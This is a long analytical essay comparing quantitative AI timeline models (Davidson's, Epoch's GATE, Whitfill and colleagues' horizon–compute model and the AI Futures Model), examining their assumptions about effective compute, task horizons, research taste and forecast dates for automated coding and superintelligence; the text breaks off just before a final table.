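GATE keeps the main parts of Davidson's framework, including effective compute, a requirement taken from Cotra (3 × 10³⁶ FLOP) and a gap between the start and the end of automation. It assumes that AI can do 10% of the labor tasks in the economy at the start of 2025. That share stays constant until effective compute comes within about six orders of magnitude of the requirement, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

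More inference can partly replace training, up to a limit. With C_T for the compute in the largest training run and ι for the factor by which an AI's inference compute increases, the level that counts toward automation is

C = C_T · ι^(1/m)

By default, m is 2 and ι can reach 100,000, so longer thinking can substitute for up to a 316-fold increase in training compute. This lowers the training run needed for full automation from 3 × 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ effective FLOP, but running the AI on the hardest tasks then takes a great deal of compute.

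The economic part works as a repeated budget decision. Each year an imaginary social planner divides world output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner also divides the available compute between training and inference. Every choice serves to maximize people's consumption over the long run, with later consumption counting for less. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest in the next round of compute. (Theorists returned to this economic feedback in 2026.)

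Erdil and colleagues make rapid expansion costly because investment would otherwise rise almost instantly. The cost of adding chips rises steeply once the stock grows faster than the normal pace of chip factory expansion, which takes about two years. About 30% of the existing stock wears out or fails each year. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware designs help only with new purchases.

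Even so, the planner invests heavily. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI says that GATE shows how explosive growth could occur with over a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI. A fifth of the model's $110 trillion world economy is $22 trillion, 110 times the $200 billion a year at which compute investment starts in the model.

With median parameters, GATE reaches AGI in 2034, according to AI Futures. Given the figures above, that means effective training compute has to grow about seven- or eightfold a year on average, since the largest run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 8.3 orders of magnitude below 10³⁴. If it grew fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier example, a run would reach 10³⁴ in early 2032.

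GATE also differs from Davidson's model in that its research equations take money as their input and do not include AI labor. Erdil and colleagues chose this partly to avoid tracking human and AI researchers separately, and they suggest that spending becomes a more sensible measure as AI takes over research. But in GATE, an AI that writes nearly all the code at an AI company speeds up progress only by making the world economy richer. GATE is therefore better suited to forecasting the automation of the economy than the automation of AI research, which could come earlier. Its automation target is also harder to reach than Davidson's because its labor tasks include manual work.

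The returns to software spending are also low. Erdil and colleagues start by estimating that each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, the same figure as Davidson's. They then reduce the exponent on research input from 0.4 to 0.14, because research labor grows less than proportionally with spending. Dividing 0.14 by the exponent of 0.32 for rising difficulty gives 0.44 doublings of efficiency per doubling of spending. GATE also caps the total software gain from 2025 onward at either 10,000- or 100,000-fold (the paper gives both values). Most progress toward full automation therefore has to come from chips and investment.

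### Why a wider gap can bring AGI sooner

In Davidson's model, a larger effective FLOP gap (the step from 20% to 100% of tasks) makes AGI arrive sooner, which surprises many people.

This happens because the requirement for AGI stays fixed while the gap changes. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is two orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³⁴. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, AI reaches 20% at 10³⁰ and starts helping with research much earlier. The period between 20% and 100% lasts longer, but it starts and ends sooner. A narrow gap has the opposite effect, with little sign of automation for a long time and then a rapid transition. Davidson concluded that avoiding AGI by 2060 probably requires both a high requirement and a narrow gap.

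When he varied the requirement, he also widened the gap, on the view that very expensive AGI would leave more room for useful AI below it:

| Requirement | Gap | Date by Cotra's method | Date in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 10³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10⁴ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 10⁶ | 2062 | 2050 |

Cotra's milestone is transformative AI, which is somewhat easier to reach than full automation, so the two date columns are not exactly comparable. Still, raising the requirement a millionfold delays the date by 19 years under her method but only 12 under Davidson's, where earlier help from AI offsets part of the increase.

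The paradox disappears if a forecaster fixes the 20% point instead, because a wider gap then means a higher requirement and a later date. Fixing that point was hard in 2023, when Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, but there is now some evidence of where it lies, at least for AI research. If training compute grew fivefold in 2025 and software efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, the largest run in January 2026 was worth about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Kwa estimates that AI was doing 25% to 50% of AI research that month. If so, AI passed the 20% mark in research with at most 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost seven orders of magnitude below 10³⁶.

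This is hard to reconcile with a gap of four orders of magnitude and a requirement of 10³⁶. If the gap is right, the requirement is about 2 × 10³³ or less, and growth of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year would reach it by mid-2029. If the requirement is right, the gap is nearly seven orders of magnitude, and the same growth would close it in autumn 2031. Both dates leave out further feedback, and both fit the updated forecast that AI Futures reports. The calculation is rough because Kwa's share is a guess and Davidson's numbers refer to tasks across the economy, which he expects to be somewhat harder to automate than AI research. But it suggests that a forecast starting from today's AI depends much less on the brain-based estimate than the 2023 version did.

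A related problem is that GATE counts software efficiency gains from the start of 2025 but uses Cotra's figure, which assumes 2020 algorithms, without reducing it for the progress in between. If software efficiency tripled each year, those five years of progress were worth 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about two years at recent growth rates. Correcting for this would make GATE's date earlier, but the requirement is so uncertain that a user could easily choose a value that cancels the correction.

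### Objections to the economics

Real companies compete, capture only part of the value of their research, and cannot know in advance how much compute is needed for automation, so they do not invest as a social planner would. Erdil and colleagues accept that their basic setup probably overstates investment in research for this reason.

GATE offers two optional corrections. One makes the planner underestimate the return on research spending, by a factor of eight at the default setting, and the planner never learns from the mistake. The other makes the planner unsure whether automation will continue to 100% or stop at some lower level. Epoch AI says the large investments persist under this uncertainty. That is a useful check, but even a cautious planner coordinates the whole world economy, and the model contains no market prices, such as interest rates or wages, to compare with real ones. Epoch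 AI also says GATE still needs calibration with real-world data before it can produce realistic predictions.

The elasticity of 0.61 has weak support as well. Erdil and colleagues derive it from estimates for the economy as a whole, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Those estimates come from a study of how easily capital replaces labor in the United States, which may differ from how easily one labor task replaces another. Using a fixed value also rules out the possibility that people and AI will find new ways to divide up work.

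Some of GATE's simplifications make its forecasts too slow. It holds technology outside AI constant, so AI never raises output by discovering better materials or production methods. Other simplifications probably make both models' forecasts too fast, since neither model includes the data that AI companies need for training. Davidson's model also has no delay between developing an AI and using it. He replies that delays should be short inside AI companies and chip factories, which face fewer regulations and have no customers to win over. He still lengthened his forecast for the transition by about 30% to allow for delays and for gathering data. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a transition in under a year, mainly because AI capabilities might jump instead of improving smoothly with compute.

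### One number for every kind of progress

Both models assume that effective compute captures everything relevant about an AI's ability. Erdil and colleagues support this with scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. They also cite a forecast by Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the human visual cortex was 1.6 million times as powerful as the machine vision systems of the day, a gap that Moore's law would close in about 40 years. Machine vision did become impressive by about 2016. But one successful forecast is weak evidence, especially since Moravec's predictions for general intelligence moved by 30 years.

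Erdil and colleagues also describe how the assumption could fail. Some improvements only reduce the compute needed for existing abilities. Distillation, for example, does this by training a small model to imitate a large one, but it does little to extend what the best models can do. A new architecture might do the reverse. If most measured software progress comes from improvements like distillation, multiplying it by physical compute overstates how close AI is to full automation.

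The time needed to move data between chips could also severely limit training runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, according to a finding cited by Erdil and colleagues. Even with longer thinking and the maximum software gain, GATE's default requirement is still 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ physical FLOP, which is inside that range. GATE does not model this limit, though companies might find ways around it.

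Neither model has a separate variable for autonomy. An agent that can work alone for three months appears once effective compute is high enough, just like an agent that can write a short script. The closest thing to a task horizon is horizon length, a quantity from Cotra's report that measures how long a model has to "think" about each training example. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds. Davidson notes that if short horizons are enough for 20% of tasks but full automation requires long ones, the gap between 20% and full automation is more than five orders of magnitude wide.

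However, horizon length affects only the choice of parameters. Once a forecaster has set the requirement and the gap, the model cannot represent a company that has plenty of effective compute but whose agents still lose track of long projects. It also cannot represent better training methods that make agents much more reliable on long tasks without a matching rise in effective compute. Its dates for research automation hold only if autonomy rises in step with effective compute, which measurements of task horizons can test.

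## Whether effective compute can stand in for autonomy

OpenAI's compute for research and training and the task horizons of its models both grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025, at nearly the same rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat the growth in compute as the cause of the longer horizons. In their model, effective compute determines how long an agent can work alone, and compute also drives the software progress that counts toward effective compute. If they are right, a forecaster needs no separate variable for autonomy, and slower growth in compute could delay autonomous agents by years.

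### Horizons as a function of compute

With h for the 50% horizon, A for software efficiency, T for training compute and E for experiment compute, the model has two equations:

h = F(A·T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The second is the usual equation for research progress, with experiment compute in place of all research effort. It leaves out researchers, both human and AI, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and labor does not. They acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, so their forecast is not evidence against one.

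When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency soon grows at r times that rate, where r is the ratio λ/β. If training compute grows at the same rate g, the horizon grows at

g(h) = ε · (1 + r) · g

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and software stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454. At that value, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. They cite an r of about 0.95 for OpenAI, which makes ε·(1 + r) about 0.89. Horizons should therefore grow almost as fast as compute, as OpenAI's horizons did.

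The formula also implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons. When Whitfill and colleagues included the contribution of human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth fell by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI labor could grow much faster than staff. If total research labor grew tenfold a year, the same formula would give a fall of only about 30%.

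### A test within model families

Two exponential trends over the same years are weak evidence that one causes the other, since spending and staff grew too. A better test compares models that share software but differ in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes gave close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced its size against its training data.

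This supports the claim that more training compute lengthens horizons, but it is weaker support for the claim that nothing else does. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from ordinary benchmark scores, and they measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally does. Both model families also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning to train agents, so the test doesn't measure what that training adds. The line flattens slightly at the top, which could mean that further increases in compute lengthen horizons less and less.

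### How long a compute slowdown would last

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In the forecast, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. As a result, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by two years, or by seven if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because more of their doublings fall after the slowdown.

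These delays assume the older trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. On the faster recent trend, agents would pass some of the milestones before the slowdown began. The table gives a rough update, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026. It assumes that the growth rates of compute and therefore of horizons halve in January 2028, which doubles the time then remaining to each milestone.

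| Milestone | Doubling every four months | With slowdown | Doubling every 196.5 days | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% | May 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 | April 2028 |
| Work-year, 50% | July 2028 | February 2029 | January 2030 | February 2032 |
| Work-month, 80% | March 2028 | May 2028 | June 2029 | December 2030 |
| Work-year, 80% | May 2029 | September 2030 | May 2031 | October 2034 |

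The same slowdown causes a delay of up to 16 months if horizons double every four months, but more than three years at the older pace. Its effect may also be smaller than the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow horizon growth only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. The model does not allow for this, because better algorithms need compute too.

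METR's investigation of Anthropic is a more direct challenge. METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI doing research rather than to faster growth in training compute. If METR is right, research labor matters much more than the model assumes.

### The software share of past growth

Tadepalli cites Whitfill and colleagues for the claim that software accounts for 46% of horizon growth. They do not give that figure themselves, and Tadepalli calculated it from their results. Given ε and the growth of horizons and training compute, Whitfill and colleagues worked out how fast software must have improved, and got about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.27 in natural logarithms. Tadepalli compared this with training compute, which grew 4.5-fold a year:

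1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46

The uncertainty is large. The confidence interval for software progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, which gives a share between 0.31 and 0.71. Using a standard estimate of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, Tadepalli gets 0.40. A decomposition of a capability index gives 0.52. (The 0.454 above is a different quantity, and its closeness to 0.46 is a coincidence.)

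If compute stopped growing, horizons would keep growing at 46% of their past rate only if software gains continued at their past pace. According to Whitfill and colleagues, growth in experiment compute drives those gains, so those gains would fade too. Tadepalli instead attributes them to research labor, which AI could keep supplying on a fixed stock of chips. The 46% figure is compatible with both explanations.

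Software's share also depends on the period. Since 2023, METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days. With ε at 0.454, that rate would require effective compute to grow about 71-fold a year. If training compute supplied 4.5-fold of that, software must have improved about 16-fold a year, which raises its share to 0.65. The highest estimate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. Software may have improved faster than anyone has measured, but changes in how companies train agents may also have lengthened horizons without a matching rise in effective compute.

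### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimated in September that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 had the longer time horizon.

This alone doesn't refute the proxy. At 3.5-fold a year, software improves by a factor of about 1.7 in the time between the two releases, so GPT-5 could have matched GPT-4.5 with around 40% less compute. But OpenAI also used the compute differently. GPT-4.5 was mainly a scale-up of pretraining, while GPT-5 relied more on post-training (the later stages that shape how a model uses what it has learned), especially reinforcement learning. To work alone for hours, an agent must plan, check intermediate results and recover from errors. Reinforcement learning rewards these skills because it strengthens whatever led to success, whereas the text prediction used in pretraining rewards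 them only indirectly.

GPT-5 can also reason at length before it answers, which uses inference compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such methods improve a model's capabilities after training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. With ε at 0.454, a tenfold increase would lengthen horizons 2.8-fold. The estimate is not about long tasks, so the gain for agents could be larger or smaller.

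A defender of effective compute can count all this as software progress (A). Researchers usually calculate A as whatever improvement training compute fails to explain, so any method that lengthens horizons raises A by definition. But then no result could count against the proxy, and it predicts little. A forecaster still has to project A, and the best data on it come from text prediction, which may be a poor guide to the next advance in reinforcement learning. According to Cunningham and colleagues, scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

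### Software gains that depend on scale

Even in pretraining, the factor by which better software multiplies compute can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small modern Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older type of network. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest level of text prediction and 29 times as much to reach a better level, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

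Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level the compute trend for notable models had reached in 2023. Combining the result with other improvements since 2012, they estimated that software efficiency had risen 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by today's standards, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

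The estimate involves a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. It also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. But if it is even roughly right, much of what looks like steady software progress came from companies training larger models with methods they already had.

Like the model of Whitfill and colleagues, this suggests that software progress would slow if compute stopped growing, but for a different reason. In their model, companies use experiment compute to find new ideas, so a company with ever more of it could keep improving its software without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues find that some ideas give their full benefit only in larger runs. Such ideas are also hard to recognize in small experiments, where their benefits look modest.

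An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues contrasts two formulas for AI capability, C:

C = A·T

C = min(A, T)·T

In the first, better software can always make up for less compute. In the second, software helps only as long as A is below T. Suppose that both start at 100, in arbitrary units, and that researchers then raise A a hundredfold:

| | A | T | A·T | min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
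| A rises a hundredfold | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| T then rises tenfold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| T rises tenfold again | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Under the first formula, the better software multiplies capability by 100 at once. If C stands for effective compute and ε is 0.454, that is equivalent to three doublings of the horizon, or a year of progress at four months per doubling. Under the second formula, the better software adds nothing until T grows. Each tenfold increase in T then raises capability a hundredfold, until T reaches A. The two formulas agree at the start and at the end, so it is hard to distinguish them using data from a period in which software and compute rose together.

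The second formula is a deliberately extreme case. Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues have conclusively shown that the first formula is wrong, which seems too strong given the extrapolation. They also suggest why the pattern might not last. Companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever more compute. If the supply of chips were fixed, human or AI researchers might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

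### If something else drives autonomy

The proxy could distort a forecast if post-training or better data lengthens horizons separately from effective compute. Suppose this accounts for half of a four-month doubling time. On that trend, agents would reach a work-year horizon at 80% reliability in May 2029.

If compute growth halves in January 2028 but post-training keeps improving as before, horizon growth falls by a quarter and agents reach the work-year in October 2029. A forecaster relying on effective compute would predict September 2030, which is 11 months too late. If instead post-training gains stop in January 2028 and compute keeps growing, horizon growth halves and agents reach the work-year in September 2030. The same forecaster would see no change in compute and still predict May 2029, which is 16 months too early.

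Data could cause either error. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pretraining data is probably a one-time gain. Post-training data may be easier to keep expanding, and AI could help design new training environments. Neither would necessarily grow in line with chips. There are few public estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

Memory could cause less regular errors. An agent that forgets in the fourth week what it learned in the first may fail at a three-month project even if it is excellent at every step. If more training compute didn't fix this, horizons would stall at around a month while effective compute kept rising. They might then jump when someone found a better way for agents to retain what they learn. The date of a work-year horizon would depend on when that happened, which can't be predicted from the past growth of compute or the horizon trend up to a month.

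## The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo published in December 2025, gives autonomy, compute and ideas separate roles. Effective compute still measures how capable an AI is, but the date of coding automation depends on how long a task horizon an AI needs to replace human coders. Once coding is automated, experiment compute limits how much this speeds up research. Progress then depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

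AI Futures divides this process into three stages. AI takes over coding in the first and research taste in the second, and in the third it improves itself without human researchers. The main milestones are:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace a company's whole coding staff, using 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the best human researcher's taste, using 1% of its compute |
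| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

The same equations apply throughout. The stages differ only in which part of the equations matters most.

### Stage 1: from horizons to an automated coder

METR's trend relates task horizons to release dates. AI Futures estimates how much effective compute companies had at each date, so it can relate horizons to effective compute instead. It then extends this relationship until the 80% horizon is long enough for an automated coder. The effective compute at that point is the amount an automated coder requires, and the date depends on how fast chips and software raise effective compute to that level.

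Like the *AI 2027* timelines model, this one allows superexponential growth, but here each doubling of the horizon takes less additional *effective compute* than the last, instead of less time. The required horizon is a guess, and the authors' guesses are far apart. In the forum discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland's requirement is about 125 years and Kokotajlo's is three. The table shows how far away each is from GPT-5's 25 minutes, in units of the effort that the first doubling takes:

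| Required horizon | Every doubling equally hard | Each doubling 10% easier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| 125 years | 19.2 | 8.7 |

Lifland's requirement of 125 years takes 5.4 more doublings than a requirement of three years. At a constant four months per doubling, that adds nearly two years. If doublings get easier, the choice between the two requirements hardly matters.

Kwa thought even a three-year horizon was far more than an AI would need to automate most coding. He also found it unclear what such a horizon means. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the same amount of feedback from a manager, or with less.

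Another commenter objected to using superexponential growth here at all. If AI can replace coders once effective compute reaches some level X, the commenter argued, superexponential growth in horizons would give AI a longer horizon at X but would not change X. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. That is reasonable if a forecaster knows roughly what horizon is enough, but guesses range from three years to 125, which suggests that nobody knows.

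Once the model has a requirement, an S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute below it. The labor on task i is

G_i = H_i + η_i · A_i

where H_i is human labor, A_i is the compute for running AI on the task, and η_i is how much labor each unit of that compute supplies. η_i is zero until AI can do the task and then rises with effective compute. A CES function combines the tasks into total coding labor:

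L = (∫ G_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

At this ρ, the elasticity of substitution is one third, so more work on one task makes up only slightly for less work on another. Unlimited AI labor multiplies coding labor by 2.8 if it covers half of the tasks and by 32 if it covers 90%, compared with 2 and 10 under Amdahl's law. The hardest tasks therefore still limit the overall gain. Current agents' success varies widely by task. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run its models.

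### Stage 2: where faster coding stops helping

Coding labor and experiment compute, K, together determine how many useful experiments a company can run. In Kwa's summary of the model, this *experiment throughput* is

X = (α · (K^0.65)^ρ + (1−α) · (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.15

The exponents inside the brackets represent diminishing returns, so doubling the coding labor counts as only a 1.4-fold increase, and doubling the compute as a 1.6-fold increase. With ρ below zero, even unlimited coding labor raises throughput only up to a ceiling. The authors are very unsure how high that ceiling is, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times today's rate of progress.

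If the ceiling is 20, which is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

| Coding labor | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| × 10 | 1.5× |
| × 100 | 2.1× |
| × 10,000 | 3.8× |
| Unlimited | 20× |

By contrast, ten times as much experiment compute would multiply throughput by 2.5. A company that has just automated its coding would therefore gain more from adding chips than from producing more code.

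The forum commenters asked why such a company couldn't move more of its chips to research. Anthropic, for example, runs its models for millions of users and might be able to double its research compute within a year. The model doesn't allow for this, because it splits compute between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed proportions. With the ceiling at 20, doubling experiment compute raises throughput by a third, the same gain as a fivefold increase in coding labor would bring. Companies would have most reason to move compute to experiments just as coding becomes cheap. But a company can double research's share of its compute only once or twice before it runs out of other uses to cut, and some of those uses earn the money that pays for new chips.

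Halstead replied that the authors had considered letting the company choose the best split but had trouble defining "best". A company that wanted to maximize its effective compute at the end of the year would devote everything to experiments first and then to training, which is unrealistic. He suspected that the fixed split wasn't optimal. Lifland added that companies with abundant AI labor could also choose research that needs fewer chips. Both points suggest that the model makes the compute bottleneck too tight.

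### Research taste as an input

Total research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste, T:

R = T · X

Taste is outside the CES function, so a chip shortage doesn't cap its contribution. A company whose researchers choose experiments that are twice as informative gets twice the research effort from the same hardware. Taste therefore becomes decisive once coding labor is abundant.

The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and a 99.9th-percentile researcher's at 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by about 1.5. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute. AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. At first AI replaces only the weakest researchers, so the average barely changes, but the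 average rises quickly once AI is better than nearly everyone.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. AI Futures assumed that AI's taste would improve about as quickly as AI had passed through the human range on various other measures, but did not measure this directly. A survey of 12 people gives some support to the assumption that each standard deviation has the same effect, though one author recommended taking the results "with a huge grain of salt". Kwa doubted that this pattern continues far beyond the human range. It implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, although the full model includes an upper limit on taste. He also thought that averaging undervalues the best researchers, who set directions for everyone else. The authors agreed that a different average would be better but hadn't had time to change it.

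A more basic objection is that taste may not be a general ability. One commenter described it as knowledge that researchers build up by running experiments, and that goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, AI's taste can't improve much faster than companies can run experiments, and chips limit taste as well as coding. The model leaves out this link and makes taste depend only on effective compute. The third stage therefore depends heavily on whether AI can learn good taste from few experiments.

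### Stage 3: the taste-only singularity

Once AI does all the research, better taste leads to better software, which improves taste further. AI Futures uses the term *taste-only singularity* for the case where this loop, without more chips or better coding, makes each doubling of research uplift take less time than the last.

The condition follows from the equation for software progress. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With training compute and throughput fixed, taste grows in proportion to S^m, and so

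dS/dt ∝ S^m · S^(1−β)

Dividing by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(m−β). If m is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If m is smaller, growth slows because the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than taste improves.

With Lifland's median parameters, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so there is no singularity. Each doubling of software efficiency takes about 5% longer than the last. Uplift doubles only once for every four doublings of software efficiency, and the ratio between successive doubling times for uplift is

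b = 2^(β/m − 1) = 1.2

Each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the last. If the first takes a year, five doublings take 7.4 years. They would take 2.8 years in the takeoff model for *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 30% less time than the last (b was about 0.7).

The median is close enough to the threshold that small parameter changes matter. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, successive doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model.

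Progress can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because in the full model the supply of chips keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. According to Kwa's summary, the median simulation takes five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. This time also depends on when the automated coder arrives. When one of the authors delayed it to around January 2040, by two different routes, superintelligence followed a little over four years later both times, compared with the 2.7 years Kwa had seen in a run with an earlier start. The difference is probably mainly because compute grows more slowly by 2040. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, since companies would also have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then, and the first AI to automate research might improve very quickly when it ran on all of them.

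### Why the forecast moved by five years

AI Futures also worked out why its new model gives later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. The comparison uses the older milestone, the superhuman coder, which has to be much faster and cheaper than an automated coder. With Lifland's median parameters, the predicted date for that milestone moves from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

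| Change | Delay | Main input concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from partial automation | About 2 years | Ideas and AI labor |
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year | Autonomy |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | About 1 year | Compute and human labor |
| Experiment compute included | About 1 year | Compute |

One of the two causes of the two years in the first row is that the old model mistakenly left out diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research output, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the new model, with β at 0.315, permanently doubling research effort raises software efficiency to at most about nine times what it would otherwise have been. If software efficiency triples each year, this is a lead of two years. In the old model, the lead would reach two years after two years and keep growing by a year every year.

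The other cause is that AI in the new model contributes less before it can do all the coding. The old model assumed that AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the eventual uplift on a logarithmic scale. If the full uplift were tenfold, AI at the halfway point would speed up research 3.2 times. In the new model, tasks that AI has not yet automated limit the overall speedup for longer. About half of this second change came from fixing a bug in the old calculation.

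The parameter updates mostly concern the horizon trend, and 0.6 years of them come from 80% horizons having grown more slowly than the old model predicted. The third row comes from new projections of how many chips and researchers the leading company will have. The last row comes from counting the chips that experiments need, whereas the old model counted only labor.

Only a small part of the five-year shift came from new data about AI. AI Futures says that improvements to the model changed its forecast more. Those improvements corrected real errors in the old model, which is a reason to trust the new one more. But two groups with the same data could still disagree by several years if one left out experiment compute or diminishing returns.

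The size of the gap also depends on which version of the old model is the baseline. The version with exponential rather than superexponential horizon growth gave September 2028, which reduces the gap to three and a quarter years.

### How much depends on the horizon curve

With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model predicts an automated coder in 2029. If the horizon trend is purely exponential, the date moves to 2034. If horizons also double every four months, as they have recently, it is 2030. Kokotajlo warned that these runs keep his required horizon fixed, although someone who believes in an exponential trend would probably interpret long horizons differently and might choose another requirement.

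In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa reports an even larger effect. Changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined a concept to pin this parameter down, and he built his own model without time horizons.

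Time horizons had grown faster since 2024, but in December 2025 it was still unclear whether this was the start of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo doubted it was, because other benchmarks, which nobody expects to grow superexponentially, had sped up too. He thought the expansion of reinforcement learning explained the speedup and would soon slow, bringing growth back toward its earlier rate.

### Model outputs and the authors' forecasts

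The authors adjust the model's results by hand for things it leaves out. Lifland's numbers from December 2025 show how much this matters:

| | Model output | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within 1 year of automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within 3 years of automated coder | 43% | 60% |

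He moved the date later because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because it assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, whose longer-running version gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He had said 2030 instead, and was glad he did. For the period after automation, he adjusted in the other direction, mainly because the model ignores AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

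Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He intuitively expected an earlier date, but he mostly deferred to the model. He trusted it less on the speed of progress after automation, a subject he thinks people understand very poorly.

### New anchors in 2026

The forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. It puts the current horizon doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, compared with Lifland's earlier median of 5.5. The update also cut the required horizon from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings.

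These changes were to the parameters the model is most sensitive to. A forum reply to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said that a solid trend in coding uplift would be significantly better to extrapolate than METR's horizons. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were using a coding uplift trend. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses": people disagree strongly about superexponential growth, and perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

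Their preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus 1. With U₀ for today's uplift, U for the uplift at full automation and D for the doubling time, the time remaining is

D · log₂((U − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder. The table shows the resulting date and how it changes with other values that AI Futures Project discusses:

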